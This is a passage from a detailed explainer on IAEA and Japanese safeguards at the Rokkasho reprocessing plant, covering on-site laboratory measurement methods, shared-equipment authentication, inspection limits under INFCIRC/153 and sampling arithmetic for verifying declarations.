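A real sample contains several plutonium isotopes, so analysts also measure a portion without the spike. The method's great advantage is that analysts do not have to recover all the plutonium. If a tenth of the mixture sticks to the glassware after the spike has mixed in, the ratio stays the same. But if the spike contains 0.1 percent less plutonium than its certificate states, the result will be 0.1 percent too high.

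Most of the extra time goes into chemistry. Analysts normally have to separate the elements first, because uranium-238 has almost the same mass as plutonium-238, and americium-241 has almost the same mass as plutonium-241.

The laboratory also has alpha spectrometers, which distinguish isotopes by the energy of the alpha particles each isotope emits. The analyst dries a tiny amount of material on a plate and counts the particles at each energy. This gives the ratio between isotopes. The method suits isotopes such as plutonium-238 and curium-244, which are present in small amounts but very radioactive. Its accuracy depends partly on the counting time. Counting 10,000 particles gives a random error of 1 percent, and halving that error takes four times as long.

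| Method | What the analyst puts in | Result | Typical error | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid K-edge densitometry | Untreated solution | Uranium and plutonium concentrations | Under 1 percent | Within a few days |
| Isotope dilution mass spectrometry | A weighed portion and a spike, usually after chemical separation | Amounts of uranium and plutonium, and their isotopes | About 0.1 percent | Slower, because of the chemistry |
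| Alpha spectrometry | A thin, dried deposit | Ratios between alpha-emitting isotopes | 1 percent from counting 10,000 particles | Depends on the counting time |

The figures for the first two methods come from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research body, which uses both methods at the French reprocessing plant at La Hague. The Rokkasho laboratory has the same types of instrument. *The safeguards analysis applied to the RRP* (2004) describes the tests those instruments had to pass before the laboratory opened, with the IAEA's target values as the standard for accuracy.

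### Choosing between speed and accuracy

Inspectors use the laboratory's results to check JNFL's figures. Some disagreement is normal because both sides make measurement errors. These errors combine by adding their squares, as in the material balance.

Suppose JNFL declares 40 kg of plutonium in a tank, and its laboratory meets the IAEA's target for the more accurate procedure, a combined error of 0.28 percent. If the inspectors' laboratory does equally well, the difference between the two measurements has a standard deviation of 0.4 percent, or 0.16 kg. If the inspectors instead use K-edge densitometry, with an error of 1 percent, the standard deviation is 0.42 kg. If they investigate differences of more than two standard deviations, the gap must exceed 0.32 kg in the first case and 0.83 kg in the second.

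K-edge densitometry is good enough to detect a missing kilogram in one tank, but much less suitable for a yearly balance, where systematic errors add up.

At Rokkasho, K-edge densitometry takes priority because of the number of samples and the deadlines. If the instrument broke down, the analysts would have to use isotope dilution, which is slower, for all its samples and might miss the deadline for verifying the inventory. *A rapid determination of high concentration Pu in safeguards samples* (Kim, Bosko and Nakazawa) describes a faster form of isotope dilution for such an emergency. The analyst skips the chemical separation, uses the mass spectrometer only for the isotopes it can measure cleanly, and measures plutonium-238 and plutonium-241 with a gamma detector.

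Kim's group tried this on 256 samples that inspectors had collected at Rokkasho between 2010 and 2017. The results were within 0.15 percent of those from the standard method for the 182 samples of pure plutonium, and within 0.10 percent for the 74 mixtures of uranium and plutonium. That looks adequate for a monthly check. A constant bias of 0.15 percent would still add up to 12 kg over a year of full production, so the standard method is still better when there is time for it.

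### Curium ratios for the waste instruments

The laboratory also supplies the curium ratios that inspectors need to estimate plutonium from the neutron counts on waste.

If each litre of dissolved fuel contains 2.5 grams of plutonium and 10 milligrams of curium-244, it has 250 times as much plutonium as curium by mass. A drum of chopped metal casings in which the counter detects 40 milligrams of curium should then hold about 10 grams of plutonium.

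Inspectors need a separate plutonium-to-curium ratio for waste on its way to the glass furnace, because the plant has by then extracted nearly all the plutonium but left the curium in the waste. If 0.5 percent of the plutonium remains, the ratio falls from 250 to 1.25, and inspectors who used the earlier figure would overestimate the plutonium by a factor of 200.

Underestimating the plutonium in the waste is more dangerous than overestimating it. If the operator added plutonium to the waste after the inspectors had taken their sample, the neutron count would barely change, because the curium gives off nearly all the neutrons. The estimate would be far too low. Inspectors therefore need to know that the sample represents the waste that goes into the glass.

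### Two inspectorates in one laboratory

The laboratory, inside JNFL's analysis building, opened on 20 December 2004, and Japan and the IAEA have run it jointly since 2005. Japan's science ministry originally owned it, and the nuclear regulator owns it now, according to a June 2026 brochure by the Nuclear Material Control Center. The center is responsible for the laboratory's safety and shares the equipment with the IAEA.

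Japan pays for most of the Nuclear Material Control Center's work. The center's budget has grown from 3.1 billion yen in fiscal 2018 to 4.1 billion in fiscal 2026, of which 3.48 billion is for inspections and analysis across the country. It had 174 staff and board members in April 2026. Its *Human and Financial Resources*, an undated page from when it had 160 staff, lists 40 chemical analysts at its laboratories in Tokai and Rokkasho. Japan also runs a technical support programme for the joint laboratory. The programme began in April 2001, and the center still listed it in 2026.

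The IAEA recruits its own analysts, who are also inspectors. Its job advertisement offered about $100,000 a year after tax, plus allowances, for a post based in Tokyo. The agency's board has to approve each inspector. Inspectors normally serve for seven years at most, so the laboratory has to keep training new people for unusually specialised work.

Sources differ on how independently the two sides work. The Nuclear Material Control Center's *Missions of the NMCC* says that each side analyses the samples independently. The Nuclear Regulation Authority says that they analyse the samples either jointly or independently, but always evaluate the data independently. The second description fits a laboratory with shared instruments better. If it is right, separate calculations cannot reveal every error, because a badly calibrated instrument would distort both sides' results.

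Ehinger and Johnson want procedures that let each party reach its own result, including control over the instruments and software and an unbroken record of where each sample has been. They also want rules on when the state may see the IAEA's data. They say the parties should agree early on who does what and who pays, since the laboratory can be expensive to build and run.

Quality control lets both sides detect a shared fault. Analysts regularly measure material whose plutonium content they already know, and investigate if the result is off. An organiser can also send the same material to several laboratories without revealing its plutonium content, and compare their results. A laboratory whose measurements have drifted by 0.3 percent will then stand out, unless they all relied on the same faulty reference material.

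Such blind tests are especially useful at Rokkasho because analysts there know that their inspection samples come from the plant around them. At Seibersdorf, according to the IAEA, samples arrive in anonymous containers with bar codes, and the scientists do not know which country they come from.

The laboratory serves only the reprocessing plant. The center's laboratory at Tokai handles samples sent by road from every other nuclear site in Japan. If that division of work continues, samples from J-MOX would have to travel several hundred kilometres to Tokai, even though a plutonium laboratory is next door.

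### When the laboratory is out of action

An accident or a serious equipment failure could close the laboratory while the plant was running. Sending all the samples elsewhere would be impractical because there would be too many and each would need preparation for shipping. *Back-up plan for On-Site Laboratory at Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* (Kikuchi, Sato and Tokai, 2023) describes JNFL's plan to let the IAEA and the Japanese regulator have safeguards samples analysed in JNFL's own laboratory instead.

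JNFL, the company under inspection, would provide the laboratory for checking its own figures, which is an obvious difficulty. It designed the laboratory for process control and plant accounting, not for safeguards. Kikuchi and colleagues list authenticating samples and analytical procedures as problems to solve.

Inspectors could reduce the risk by watching the work, adding samples of known content that JNFL could not recognise, and sending a few duplicate samples to Seibersdorf. These measures would probably make the arrangement acceptable for a few weeks, but a weak basis for a year's accounts. An accident that closed the analysis building might also put both laboratories out of use.

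The IAEA already knows a good deal about JNFL's laboratory, which analyses thousands of samples. Since 2012, the agency, the Japanese authorities and JNFL have held several technical reviews of the laboratory's work (Sato, Toervenyi and colleagues, 2014, *Technical Review of Operator's Destructive Analyses at the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant*). The reviewers read its quality-control documents, watch staff demonstrate their methods and look at how well it does in comparisons with other laboratories. They also check whether JNFL has kept its earlier promises to improve, and they end each review with recommendations.

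These reviews matter even when the joint laboratory is working normally, because the alarm threshold for the MUF depends partly on JNFL's estimates of its own errors. If JNFL overstated those errors, a real loss could be mistaken for measurement uncertainty. The Nuclear Regulation Authority expects checks on JNFL's progress to continue after Rokkasho enters commercial operation.

### Sellafield and La Hague

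Europe had on-site laboratories before Japan did. Euratom, which applies the European Union's own safeguards, opened one at Sellafield in England and another at La Hague in France around 2000. The Euratom treaty covers all civil nuclear material in member states, including those with nuclear weapons. Analysts from the Joint Research Centre in Karlsruhe, Germany, operated both laboratories, and neither Britain nor France shared in running them.

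The Sellafield laboratory cost £5.1 million and could analyse up to 1,000 samples a year, with results within 48 hours, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Euratom opens UK laboratory*. When it opened, the IAEA was already planning a similar one in Japan (CORDIS's *Breakthrough for nuclear safeguards as onsite laboratory is inaugurated in Sellafield*).

CORDIS's *JRC's onsite nuclear safety labs mark 10th anniversary* put the analysts' workload at around 800 samples a year when the two European sites were reprocessing about 2,000 tonnes of fuel a year, or about 0.4 samples per tonne. Rokkasho's planned 350 samples for 800 tonnes would give a similar rate of 0.44 per tonne.

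The European laboratories divided the work in a similar way. *The Euratom Safeguards On-Site Laboratories at the Reprocessing Plants of La Hague* (Casteleyn, Duinslaeger and colleagues, 2010) reports that analysts measured most samples with X-rays and gamma rays, and used isotope dilution on about 10 percent to calibrate and check the faster methods. It also reports that accuracy improved from about 1 percent at the start to better than 0.1 percent. The 0.1 percent figure presumably applies to isotope dilution, since the Joint Research Centre still gives an error of up to 1 percent for K-edge densitometry.

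Euratom staffed the Sellafield laboratory without British involvement, but its role there still ended when Britain left the organisation. THORP had stopped reprocessing in 2018, which removed much of the reason for the laboratory. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) took over domestic safeguards at 11 p.m. on 31 December 2020 (ONR, 2020). The *Agreement on the withdrawal of the United Kingdom* (2020) made Euratom's safeguards equipment in the country British property and required Britain to pay the EU for it. Power Technology named Sellafield as one of five sites with such equipment, so the transfer probably included the laboratory's instruments.

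The Joint Research Centre's overview of its work for Euratom now lists only one on-site laboratory, at La Hague. The Commission's energy department owns it, and two or three analysts travel there from Karlsruhe each week for about 45 weeks a year. They have analysed around 15,000 samples in just over two decades. The Covid-19 pandemic closed the laboratory for only a few extra weeks.

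## Equipment shared by inspectors, state and operator

The LASCAR forum, which advised the IAEA before JNFL built Rokkasho, recommended that inspectors at large reprocessing plants share instruments with the state and sometimes with the operator. Such joint-use equipment saves money and space, but each party must be able to trust its own conclusions, and at Rokkasho one of the parties is JNFL, the company under inspection.

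*The Conclusions of the LASCAR Forum* (Kurihara) reports that the forum met 19 times and concluded that a wide range of techniques was available for effective safeguards at large commercial plants. Plant operators took part (Jennekens and Someya, *A Progress Report on LASCAR*, 1990). Operators had a reason to favour sharing equipment, since separate instruments for inspectors take up room in their buildings.

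Ehinger and Johnson describe the forum's advice in two slightly different ways. They first list among its findings that separate equipment is preferable and that using the operator's instruments is "sometimes unavoidable". Later they write that the forum recommended shared systems, preferably the operator's own. In both versions, the forum wanted proper authentication, which means showing that data come from the stated instrument and that nobody has altered them.

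The IAEA also has a legal reason to share equipment. Its safeguards agreements require it to make full use of the state's accounting system and avoid unnecessary duplication, as Tolk and Zendel (2009) point out in *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment*. Johnson and Ehinger write that the IAEA could not afford to equip a large commercial plant by itself.

At Rokkasho, sharing is the rule:

| Users | Groups of equipment | Examples |
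|---|---|---|
| IAEA and state | 12 | Cameras and detectors at the fuel ponds, the canister station, the 12 most accurate tank gauges |
| IAEA, state and JNFL | 5 | Neutron detectors on the glove boxes, gauges on 80 other vessels |
| IAEA alone | 1 | Portable detector and scale for uranium bottles |

### Whom the IAEA has to guard against

The IAEA wants three assurances before it relies on a shared instrument:

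- The data are genuine, and nobody has altered, removed or replaced them.
- The operator cannot use the inspectors' readings to prepare its declaration.
- The state cannot use its knowledge of the system to help the operator defeat the checks.

IAEA staff must treat the partners they share equipment with as potential adversaries, unless the head of the IAEA orders otherwise. This is awkward with the state's inspectors, who work alongside the IAEA's and run the on-site laboratory with them. Tolk and Zendel report that frustrated partners often ask, "Why don't you trust us?" They answer that such trust would often allow the partner to alter the equipment or the data.

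Tolk and Zendel assume an adversary with the resources of a government, who knows everything about the system except the passwords and secret keys. It can probably get a copy of the equipment to practise on, and it can make perfect counterfeits of any enclosure it damages. People sometimes ask whether anyone has ever tried to tamper with the IAEA's equipment, and Tolk and Zendel say "I don't know" is the only valid answer without adequate protection.

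### Declaration first, readings later

Neither JNFL nor the state may see the inspectors' readings until JNFL has submitted its declaration. Otherwise, JNFL could adjust the declaration to take advantage of measurement errors.

Suppose a tank holds 40 kg of plutonium and the inspectors measure it with a random error of 0.1 kg. If their reading is 39.9 kg, an operator who has seen it can declare 39.9 kg and keep 100 grams, and the two figures will match. When the reading is too high, the operator declares the true amount. About half the readings will be too low, by 80 grams on average. Over 200 tankfuls, the operator could keep 8 kg, enough for a bomb, and no declaration would differ suspiciously from the inspectors' reading.

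The trick requires the operator to know the true amount better than the inspectors do. Inspectors might also notice that the declared figure was never higher than their own, so a careful operator would take less and add some random errors. An operator that must declare first cannot use the trick, because it does not know whether the inspectors' reading will be high or low.

The rule prevents JNFL from using the shared data right away, so its own accounting system has to be fast. Sharing may not be appropriate if the delay would cause serious problems for an operator, according to Tolk, Merkle and Aparo (2008), in *The Impact of Safeguards Authentication Measures on the Facility Operator*.

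The rule cannot protect the readings from the 80 vessels where the IAEA copies the signal from JNFL's sensors, because JNFL already sees those readings. But inspectors can withhold their laboratory results for plutonium concentration until JNFL has made its declaration.

A state with access to live data would also see when an instrument or electronic seal had failed, and could use the gap in monitoring. Tolk and Zendel therefore want inspectors to treat all unencrypted data as shared once it leaves a protected enclosure.

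### Protecting the equipment and the data

The first layer of protection is physical. Sensors, electronics and any cables that carry raw signals sit inside tamper-indicating enclosures. Long cables run through special conduit with sealed junction boxes. These enclosures cannot keep a government out, but they show marks if anyone opens them.

Inspectors have to examine the surfaces regularly and need scaffolding to reach some of them. The operator has to provide an escort each time. It is also not allowed to open the equipment without an inspector present, so repairs may have to wait.

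Electronic protection reduces the need for conduit. A device near the sensor combines each reading with a secret key to produce a short code, which acts as a signature, and sends both the reading and the code. If someone changes the reading on the way, it will no longer match the code. The code also covers the time of the measurement, which stops an operator from replaying last week's data while emptying the tank. Signed data can travel through ordinary cables. Tolk and colleagues report that in at least one installation the data cross the host country's network and are stored on its computers.

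The IAEA has to encrypt readings that the operator is not yet allowed to see, because a signature does not stop anyone from reading the data. The IAEA can release the readings after it receives the declaration.

The same approach can work with an operator's own instrument. *An Analysis of Shared-Use Equipment for Safeguards* (Finch, Hamel and colleagues, 2019) describes a device from Sandia National Laboratories that sits in the signal path, as close to the sensor as possible. It sends inspectors a secure, exact copy of the data while the original continues to the operator. Sandia has tested it at Springfields, a nuclear fuel site in England.

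### False readings from genuine instruments

A signature shows that a reading came from the right sensor, but the reading can still be misleading. An operator could put shielding in front of a neutron detector, or a radioactive source next to it. Even the IAEA's 12 independent tank gauges connect to air tubes that are part of the plant, so a leak or a hidden valve in a tube would produce a false reading with a valid signature.

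Inspectors can test a radiation detector with a sealed reference source, which gives off a known amount of radiation. Californium-252, a common neutron source, loses half its strength in about 2.6 years. A detector that counted 10,000 neutrons a second from a new source should, a year later, count about 7,700 with the source in the same position. A lower count could mean a fault or hidden shielding. The seal is important because an operator could otherwise swap in a weaker source and make a good detector look faulty.

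In a study that included monitoring of stored nuclear-weapon material, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory lists tests with trusted calibration sources as one part of authentication. Another part is examining randomly chosen hardware and software, which makes tampering with any of it risky.

Inspectors can attach a portable pressure gauge to the tanks and compare its reading with the installed gauge's. Other portable testers check the cables. One type sends a pulse of light down an optical fibre and times any echo from a break or a joint. Light in glass travels about 200 metres in a microsecond, so an echo that returns after one microsecond comes from a point 100 metres away. If the drawings show no joint there, someone may have tapped the line.

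Comparing neighbouring tanks also makes a false signal harder to keep up. If JNFL faked a steady level to hide a theft, it would have to falsify the next tank's gauge too, and every one after it until the liquid reached a tank with one of the IAEA's own gauges. A computer could easily falsify dozens of digital signals consistently, so the method depends on having enough independent gauges along the line.

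### Asking outsiders to break in

Before the IAEA authorises any equipment, it has its own experts or an outside party check it for weaknesses. Shared equipment needs a further analysis of how the partners will use it, and the IAEA's deputy director general for safeguards must approve each arrangement. Later changes to the equipment may require a new analysis.

Ehinger and Johnson want third-party tests for every system, including those that only the IAEA uses. That seems sensible, since designers can easily overlook some weaknesses. For example, a motion sensor may switch on a camera when someone walks past. Tolk and Zendel warn that an adversary who can detect the trigger signal can learn how sensitive the sensor is, and perhaps how to move without setting it off. A designer who checked only that the camera worked would miss this problem. Tolk and Zendel recommend disguising the signal.

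### What sharing cost at Rokkasho

Most of the systems installed at Rokkasho were designed with few if any authentication features. Adding them later raised the total cost significantly, and Ehinger and Johnson think early consultation and proper vulnerability tests would have avoided this. Tolk and colleagues describe an unnamed plant that later had to install several hundred metres of conduit because its designers had run long unprotected cables between the sensors and the electronics that digitised the signals. Putting the electronics closer to the sensors would have made much of the conduit unnecessary.

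Four years before construction began at Rokkasho, *Authentication of Operator-Designed Monitoring Systems* (Sonnier, Mangan and colleagues, 1989) discussed how to protect such equipment and its data from tampering. LASCAR also asked for authentication. But the IAEA's policy paper on joint use took effect only in April 2006, the year the test runs began, which may help explain why so much of the work came late.

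Inspectors had planned to share JNFL's system for measuring plutonium in waste drums from the powder section, but authenticating it would have cost more than it was worth. Instead, they check randomly chosen drums with a gamma detector on a trolley. This alternative was easy because an inspector can stand next to a drum, but it would not work for a tank behind thick concrete.

Ehinger and Johnson conclude that the IAEA, the state and the operator should each have independent instruments wherever possible. They write that it might even have been cheaper if the IAEA had owned and controlled the equipment from the start. They accept that lack of space will always force the parties to share some systems.

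Johnson's years on the project give this verdict weight, but it is a judgement from experience, not a costed comparison. It also doesn't separate how much of the expense may have come from sharing the equipment and how much from adding the protection too late. The experience at Rokkasho is clear evidence against late changes, but weaker evidence against sharing that is planned from the start.

### Planned sharing at J-MOX

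J-MOX should provide a better test. Chew and colleagues, who include staff of the IAEA, the Japanese government and JNFL, write that the plant would be impossible to safeguard without sharing resources, and that the parties decided to share them at the earliest stage. Shimizu and Ikegame of JNFL say in *Experiences and Challenges of Safeguards By Design for J-MOX* that the company began studying the safeguards design in the 1990s to learn early how inspectors' equipment would affect the layout, ventilation and electricity supply.

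A joint technical committee has overseen the shared equipment since early 2006. It reviews the requirements, designs, test plans and results, and must approve each stage before the next begins. The partners use standard components and data software so that instruments from different suppliers work together and cost less to maintain. Since 2023 they have held video meetings every two weeks, where JNFL uses 3D models to show where equipment could go in rooms that have not been built yet.

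In January 2024 an engineer who had worked on J-MOX at JNFL joined the IAEA's project team, in a post Japan provides free of charge. The engineer reviews drawings and helps the two sides understand each other. The engineer's knowledge should not weaken a system that is secure against an adversary who knows everything except the keys, so having someone from the inspected company on the team need not be a security risk.

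Despite early planning, the IAEA still had no settled way in 2024 to authenticate its copy of the signals from JNFL's glove-box detectors. Safety rules introduced after the Fukushima accident also forced changes to the building, which affected some of the safeguards equipment. The plant is unfinished, and the praise for the cooperation comes from the partners themselves. It is therefore too early to say whether sharing equipment there will cost less than separate instruments would have.

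The IAEA's guide for plant designers, *International Safeguards in the Design of Reprocessing Plants*, advises them to include authentication in the design before anyone buys the equipment, because leaving it out can make an instrument unusable for safeguards. The guide also suggests a compromise in which the operator and the IAEA share sensors but have separate data systems, with as few physical connections between them as possible.

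### Papers under two seals

Inspectors need detailed drawings to check that a plant matches its declared design. Some of these contain trade secrets, and others could help another country build a reprocessing plant. Ehinger and Johnson say that such drawings should stay at the plant, in a controlled area under the seals of both the IAEA and the state.

The IAEA's seal would show if JNFL had replaced a drawing with one that matched a secret alteration, and the state's seal would show if inspectors had opened the store on their own to copy something. Inspectors can still return years later and compare the original drawing with the equipment. This arrangement might also suit chip makers.

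The drawback is that specialists in Vienna cannot consult the papers at their desks. Johnson and Ehinger want as few documents as possible to be handled this way. They add that inspectors can often verify a sensitive feature indirectly, by watching tests or checking the equipment around it. For example, inspectors can measure how much liquid a vessel holds without seeing a drawing of its interior.

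Double seals also help only if the operator agrees to provide the papers. At the older plant in Tokai, the IAEA had continuing trouble getting information about the process because the operator often considered it proprietary.

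## Design checks, resident inspectors and surprise visits

Inspectors compare the operator's drawings with the actual pipes and tanks to check that the operator built what it declared. The IAEA calls this design information verification. It matters most at the front of a reprocessing plant, where a hidden pipe could carry dissolved fuel around the measuring tank and, as with the leak at THORP, keep the plutonium out of the accounts. The best time to look for such a pipe is during construction, because once the plant runs, the equipment is in closed, radioactive rooms called cells, which people can rarely enter.

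### Checks during construction

In the early years, an operator had to give the IAEA design information only six months before start-up, when the plant was already built. JNFL supplied its preliminary design for Rokkasho much earlier, so inspectors could visit the site and plan their work. According to Ehinger and Johnson, JNFL's contracts still made design changes very difficult, and at that stage the IAEA could not say exactly what it needed.

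Rokkasho has far too many pipes, tanks and valves for inspectors to check them all. They checked all of the most important features and a random sample of the rest, with smaller samples for less important features. They also traced and documented the critical pipe runs. JNFL could have altered something after a check, so inspectors went back to randomly chosen cells just before workers closed them for good.

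The European Commission's Joint Research Centre developed a laser scanner for this work at the request of the IAEA's Rokkasho project office. It measures pipes and other structures inside a cell and stores the measurements digitally. Inspectors can scan the cell again later to see whether anyone has added or moved a pipe. But the scanner could not go back into cells that had since become contaminated, and in 2010 Johnson and Ehinger were still asking for a version that could.

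Inspectors also have to know how much each tank holds at each level, because a pressure gauge gives only the height of the liquid. To calibrate a tank, engineers pour in measured amounts of liquid and record the gauge reading after each one. Suppose an operator rigged the calibration so that every volume came out 1 percent too low. A tankful with 40 kg of plutonium would appear to hold 39.6 kg, and after 20 tankfuls the operator would have 8 kg that was not in the accounts. Giving the inspectors their own gauge would not help, because they would still use the false calibration to convert its correct height readings into volumes.

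JNFL's control system monitors hundreds of vessels. The IAEA decided that just under 100 of them mattered for safeguards, and it divided these into three grades:

| Importance of the vessel | What the IAEA did |
|---|---|
| Highest | Inspectors followed three complete calibration runs |
| Medium | Inspectors watched at least one run and recorded their own data |
| Lower | The IAEA worked out its own calibration equations from JNFL's data |

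The work was slow and took a lot of staff. The crew often set up the calibration equipment inside a cell that would later be closed, so future checks will have to bring the liquid in from outside, sometimes through different pipes. If the result differs slightly from the original, it will be hard to tell whether the tank has changed or only the method. Johnson and Ehinger recommend that future plants install permanent calibration equipment and use it from the start.

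### The sheaths in the input tank

Because so much depends on the measuring tank at the front of the plant, Japanese engineers built an exact copy at a demonstration site to study how it worked before installing the real one. Cold tests, which take place before any nuclear material enters the plant, still revealed a major flaw.

The tubes that measure pressure by bubbling air into the liquid had sheaths to hold them steady during mixing. Some air collected under the sheaths and made the pressure readings wrong. At the IAEA's request, JNFL cut the sheaths away, which Ehinger and Johnson say took a lot of time and money.

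If both tubes in this tank read 100 pascals too high in a solution of 1,400 kg per cubic metre, the calculated level would be 7 millimetres too high. With the tank filled to 2 metres, that is an error of 0.36 percent, or about 29 kg of plutonium over a year in which 8,000 kg passes through. The repair would have been far harder once the tank had held dissolved fuel, because nobody could have worked beside the tank.

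### Adding safeguards to a finished plant

The IAEA became involved in the Tokai reprocessing plant too late and had little or no say in its design, and the builders had not treated safeguards as a priority. The first safeguards equipment added afterwards was either unusable or inadequate.

In 1987, about ten years after the plant opened, the IAEA began an improvement plan that listed 28 needs. In 1995 it combined the remaining work into 11 tasks. One problem was that the IAEA still did not understand the plant's operations well enough. Another was the cabling for new instruments, which the plant needed because the original ones could not send data to a computer. Ehinger and Johnson describe laying data lines in a finished plant as nearly impossible.

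Some decisions at Tokai still make work for inspectors. The IAEA strongly recommended that the operator set the fuel's chopped metal casings in cement so that safeguards on them could end, as they do for waste in glass. The operator did not do this, so although it has taken the casings off its inventory, they must stay under safeguards, and the IAEA keeps the right to check them.

### Inspectors around the clock

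The IAEA also needs to know how an operator uses a plant once it is built. Before unattended instruments existed, inspectors had to be on site to observe this.

Resident inspection goes back to the customers' agents at the West Valley reprocessing plant in 1969. The plant ran in short campaigns. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which owned much of the fuel, kept a resident inspector there who monitored the contract as much as the safeguards rules. The IAEA copied this arrangement for the two campaigns it followed. Its inspectors lived near the plant during each campaign and came in for the important measurements.

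Karlsruhe ran continuously, so inspectors were on duty or on call at all times. At Tokai, one inspector worked each of the three shifts. The Los Alamos paper *IAEA verification of materials accounting in commercial reprocessing plants* was written when no plant under IAEA safeguards could reprocess more than 210 tonnes a year. It predicted that larger plants with near-real-time accountancy might need inspectors present all the time, because frequent material balances must be verified promptly.

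Rokkasho is one of the few places where the IAEA keeps a continuous presence, according to *Opportunities for Process Monitoring Techniques at Delayed Access Facilities* (Curtis, Gitau and colleagues, 2013). The plan is for inspectors to work alongside the unattended instruments. They also go at short notice to selected points in the plant to take samples, watch operations or read the operating records.

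### What a person notices

Ehinger and Johnson think Karlsruhe's old-fashioned equipment made it easier to inspect than more modern plants. An inspector could glance at the paper charts and see what the process was doing, whereas inspectors at later plants had to search databases. Karlsruhe was also small enough for inspectors to learn their way around. They learned which activities were routine, so they could tell when something needed a closer look and ask about it.

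An instrument records only what its designers chose to measure. A neutron detector beside a door will not register a new pipe across the room, or a maintenance crew working on a day when no maintenance is scheduled. An inspector walking past might notice either, and can ask two people about it separately. In a more ordinary case at Rokkasho, anyone who had tested the three backup lamps when JNFL finished the wiring in January 2018 would have found one already not working, five years before the cell went dark.

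Resident inspectors cannot go everywhere in the plant, though. INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model for safeguards agreements, restricts routine inspections to the plant's records and to "strategic points" that the IAEA and the state have agreed. Inspectors may not operate equipment or give orders to staff, so they have to ask the operator to carry out any test they want. The state may send its own people with the inspectors, as long as this causes no delay, and may reject a particular inspector.

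### The legal ceiling

Paragraph 80 of INFCIRC/153 limits the amount of routine inspection. For a plant that handles plutonium, the yearly maximum is

person-days = 30 × √E

where E is the plant's inventory or its annual throughput at nominal capacity, whichever is greater, in effective kilograms. For plutonium, an effective kilogram is simply a kilogram. A person-day is a day on which one inspector has access to the plant for up to eight hours.

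For 8,000 kg the ceiling is 30 × 89.4, or about 2,700 person-days. Keeping one inspector on each of three daily shifts all year would use 1,095. Rokkasho could therefore have two inspectors on every shift, with about 500 person-days left for the inventory checks.

Because of the square root, a large plant gets much less inspection per kilogram. A plant with Karlsruhe's output of 300 kg a year would have a ceiling of about 520 person-days, or 1.7 per kilogram, compared with 0.34 at Rokkasho. But 520 person-days would not cover even one inspector on every shift all year, which may be one reason some of Karlsruhe's inspectors were only on call.

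The rules are different for other kinds of site:

| Site | Yearly ceiling | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor or sealed store | 50 person-days | |
| Plant with plutonium, or uranium enriched above 5 percent | 30 × √E, but at least 450 person-days | 8,000 kg of plutonium: 2,683 |
| Other plants | 100 + 0.4 × E | 500 tonnes of uranium enriched to 4 percent: 420 |
| Any plant with no more than 5 effective kilograms | One routine inspection | |

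A quantity of enriched uranium in effective kilograms is its weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of its enrichment, so 500 tonnes at 4 percent count as 800 effective kilograms. The allowances for a state's sites add up to a total for each category. A state that thinks inspectors are concentrating unduly on one plant can ask for consultations. The state and the IAEA can agree to change the limits if the agency's board approves.

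The formula sets a maximum, and the IAEA has to keep routine inspections to the minimum that still works. Nuclear Engineering International reported that IAEA inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days at sites around the world in 2023. In April 2026, Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority told plant operators that the country accounts for more than 20 percent of the IAEA's inspection person-days. If that share also holds for calendar days, Japan gets roughly 2,800 of them.

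This comparison is rough because the units and years do not quite match, but it suggests that all of Japan, with Rokkasho idle, now gets about as much inspection as the formula would allow at Rokkasho alone. If the IAEA used that full allowance, its worldwide inspection total could rise by almost a fifth.

The more recent worldwide figures are for visits rather than days. The IAEA carried out more than 3,000 field verifications at over 1,300 sites in 2024. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports nearly 3,000 for 2025 and nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras. Rokkasho's 70 or so cameras would be about a twentieth of that camera total.

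Japan also sends its own inspectors, who spent 2,075 person-days at 124 sites in 2024, including the days they accompanied the IAEA, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *我が国における令和6年（2024年）の保障措置活動の実施結果* (2025). The Nuclear Material Control Center supplied 1,798 of those days and the regulator's staff 277. In 2025 the regulator's staff spent 144 person-days on inspections, up from 114 the year before, according to its *我が国における令和7年（2025年）の保障措置活動の実施結果* (2026). The regulator has added seven inspector posts over two fiscal years because it expects more work at Rokkasho.

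### Mailboxes and visits without warning

Plants that make low-enriched uranium fuel do not need inspectors on every shift, but uranium arrives and fuel leaves all the time, so an inspector who comes on a scheduled date sees only what is there that day. The operator also has time to prepare, because INFCIRC/153 normally requires a week's notice for these plants, compared with 24 hours for a plutonium plant. However, it allows the IAEA to make some routine inspections at random without notice.

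To make random visits useful, the IAEA has the operator post declarations of its stocks, their movements and its operations in a "mailbox" at agreed intervals. The mailbox can be a sealed box or, as Curtis and colleagues describe, an electronic one, but the operator must not be able to change a declaration after posting it. Inspectors then arrive on a day the operator could not predict and compare the latest declarations with what is in the plant.

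Suppose an operator has replaced the uranium in five fuel assemblies with a substitute. Before it knows whether inspectors are coming, it has to either declare the assemblies as genuine and risk inspectors measuring one, or leave them out of its declaration and explain where the uranium went.

The assemblies also have to stay at the plant for a while after the declaration so that inspectors can find them there. If false assemblies stay for five working days and inspectors come on ten random days out of 250, there is about a 19 percent chance of a visit during those five days. If the operator did this ten times in a year, in separate weeks, there would be a 90 percent chance of at least one visit while false assemblies were there. The inspectors would still have to pick one of the false assemblies to measure.

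A surprise visit also loses much of its value if inspectors have to wait at the gate. Curtis and colleagues note that the state's representative may not have arrived, the right staff may be absent, the inspectors may need safety training or a radiation scan, or the guards may not know the rules. Any of these reasons can be genuine, but a delay could also give an operator time to shut down or disguise an undeclared process.

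Checking declared assemblies will not reveal fuel that an operator makes secretly from undeclared uranium. To detect such fuel, Curtis and colleagues suggest putting a camera and a radiation sensor at the entrance to the furnace that bakes the pellets, to count the trays going in. Inspectors could multiply the number of trays by the average mass and enrichment, and compare the total with the mailbox declarations. Curtis and colleagues think that developing, installing and maintaining this equipment would probably cost too much.

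### How many items to check

Inspectors at an item facility, or in the finished-fuel store of a fuel plant, rarely have time to measure everything. The number they need to check is approximately

n = N × (1 − b^(1/d))

Here N is the number of items, d is the number of falsified items, and b is the accepted chance of missing all of them. The chance that one false item escapes a sample of n is 1 − n/N, so the chance that all d escape is about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to b and solving for n gives the formula.

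If a store holds 200 assemblies, five of them false, and inspectors want a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the false ones, they need to check about 90. The accepted chance of missing all five, b, is 0.05, and its fifth root is 0.549. The sample size, n, is therefore 200 × (1 − 0.549), or about 90.
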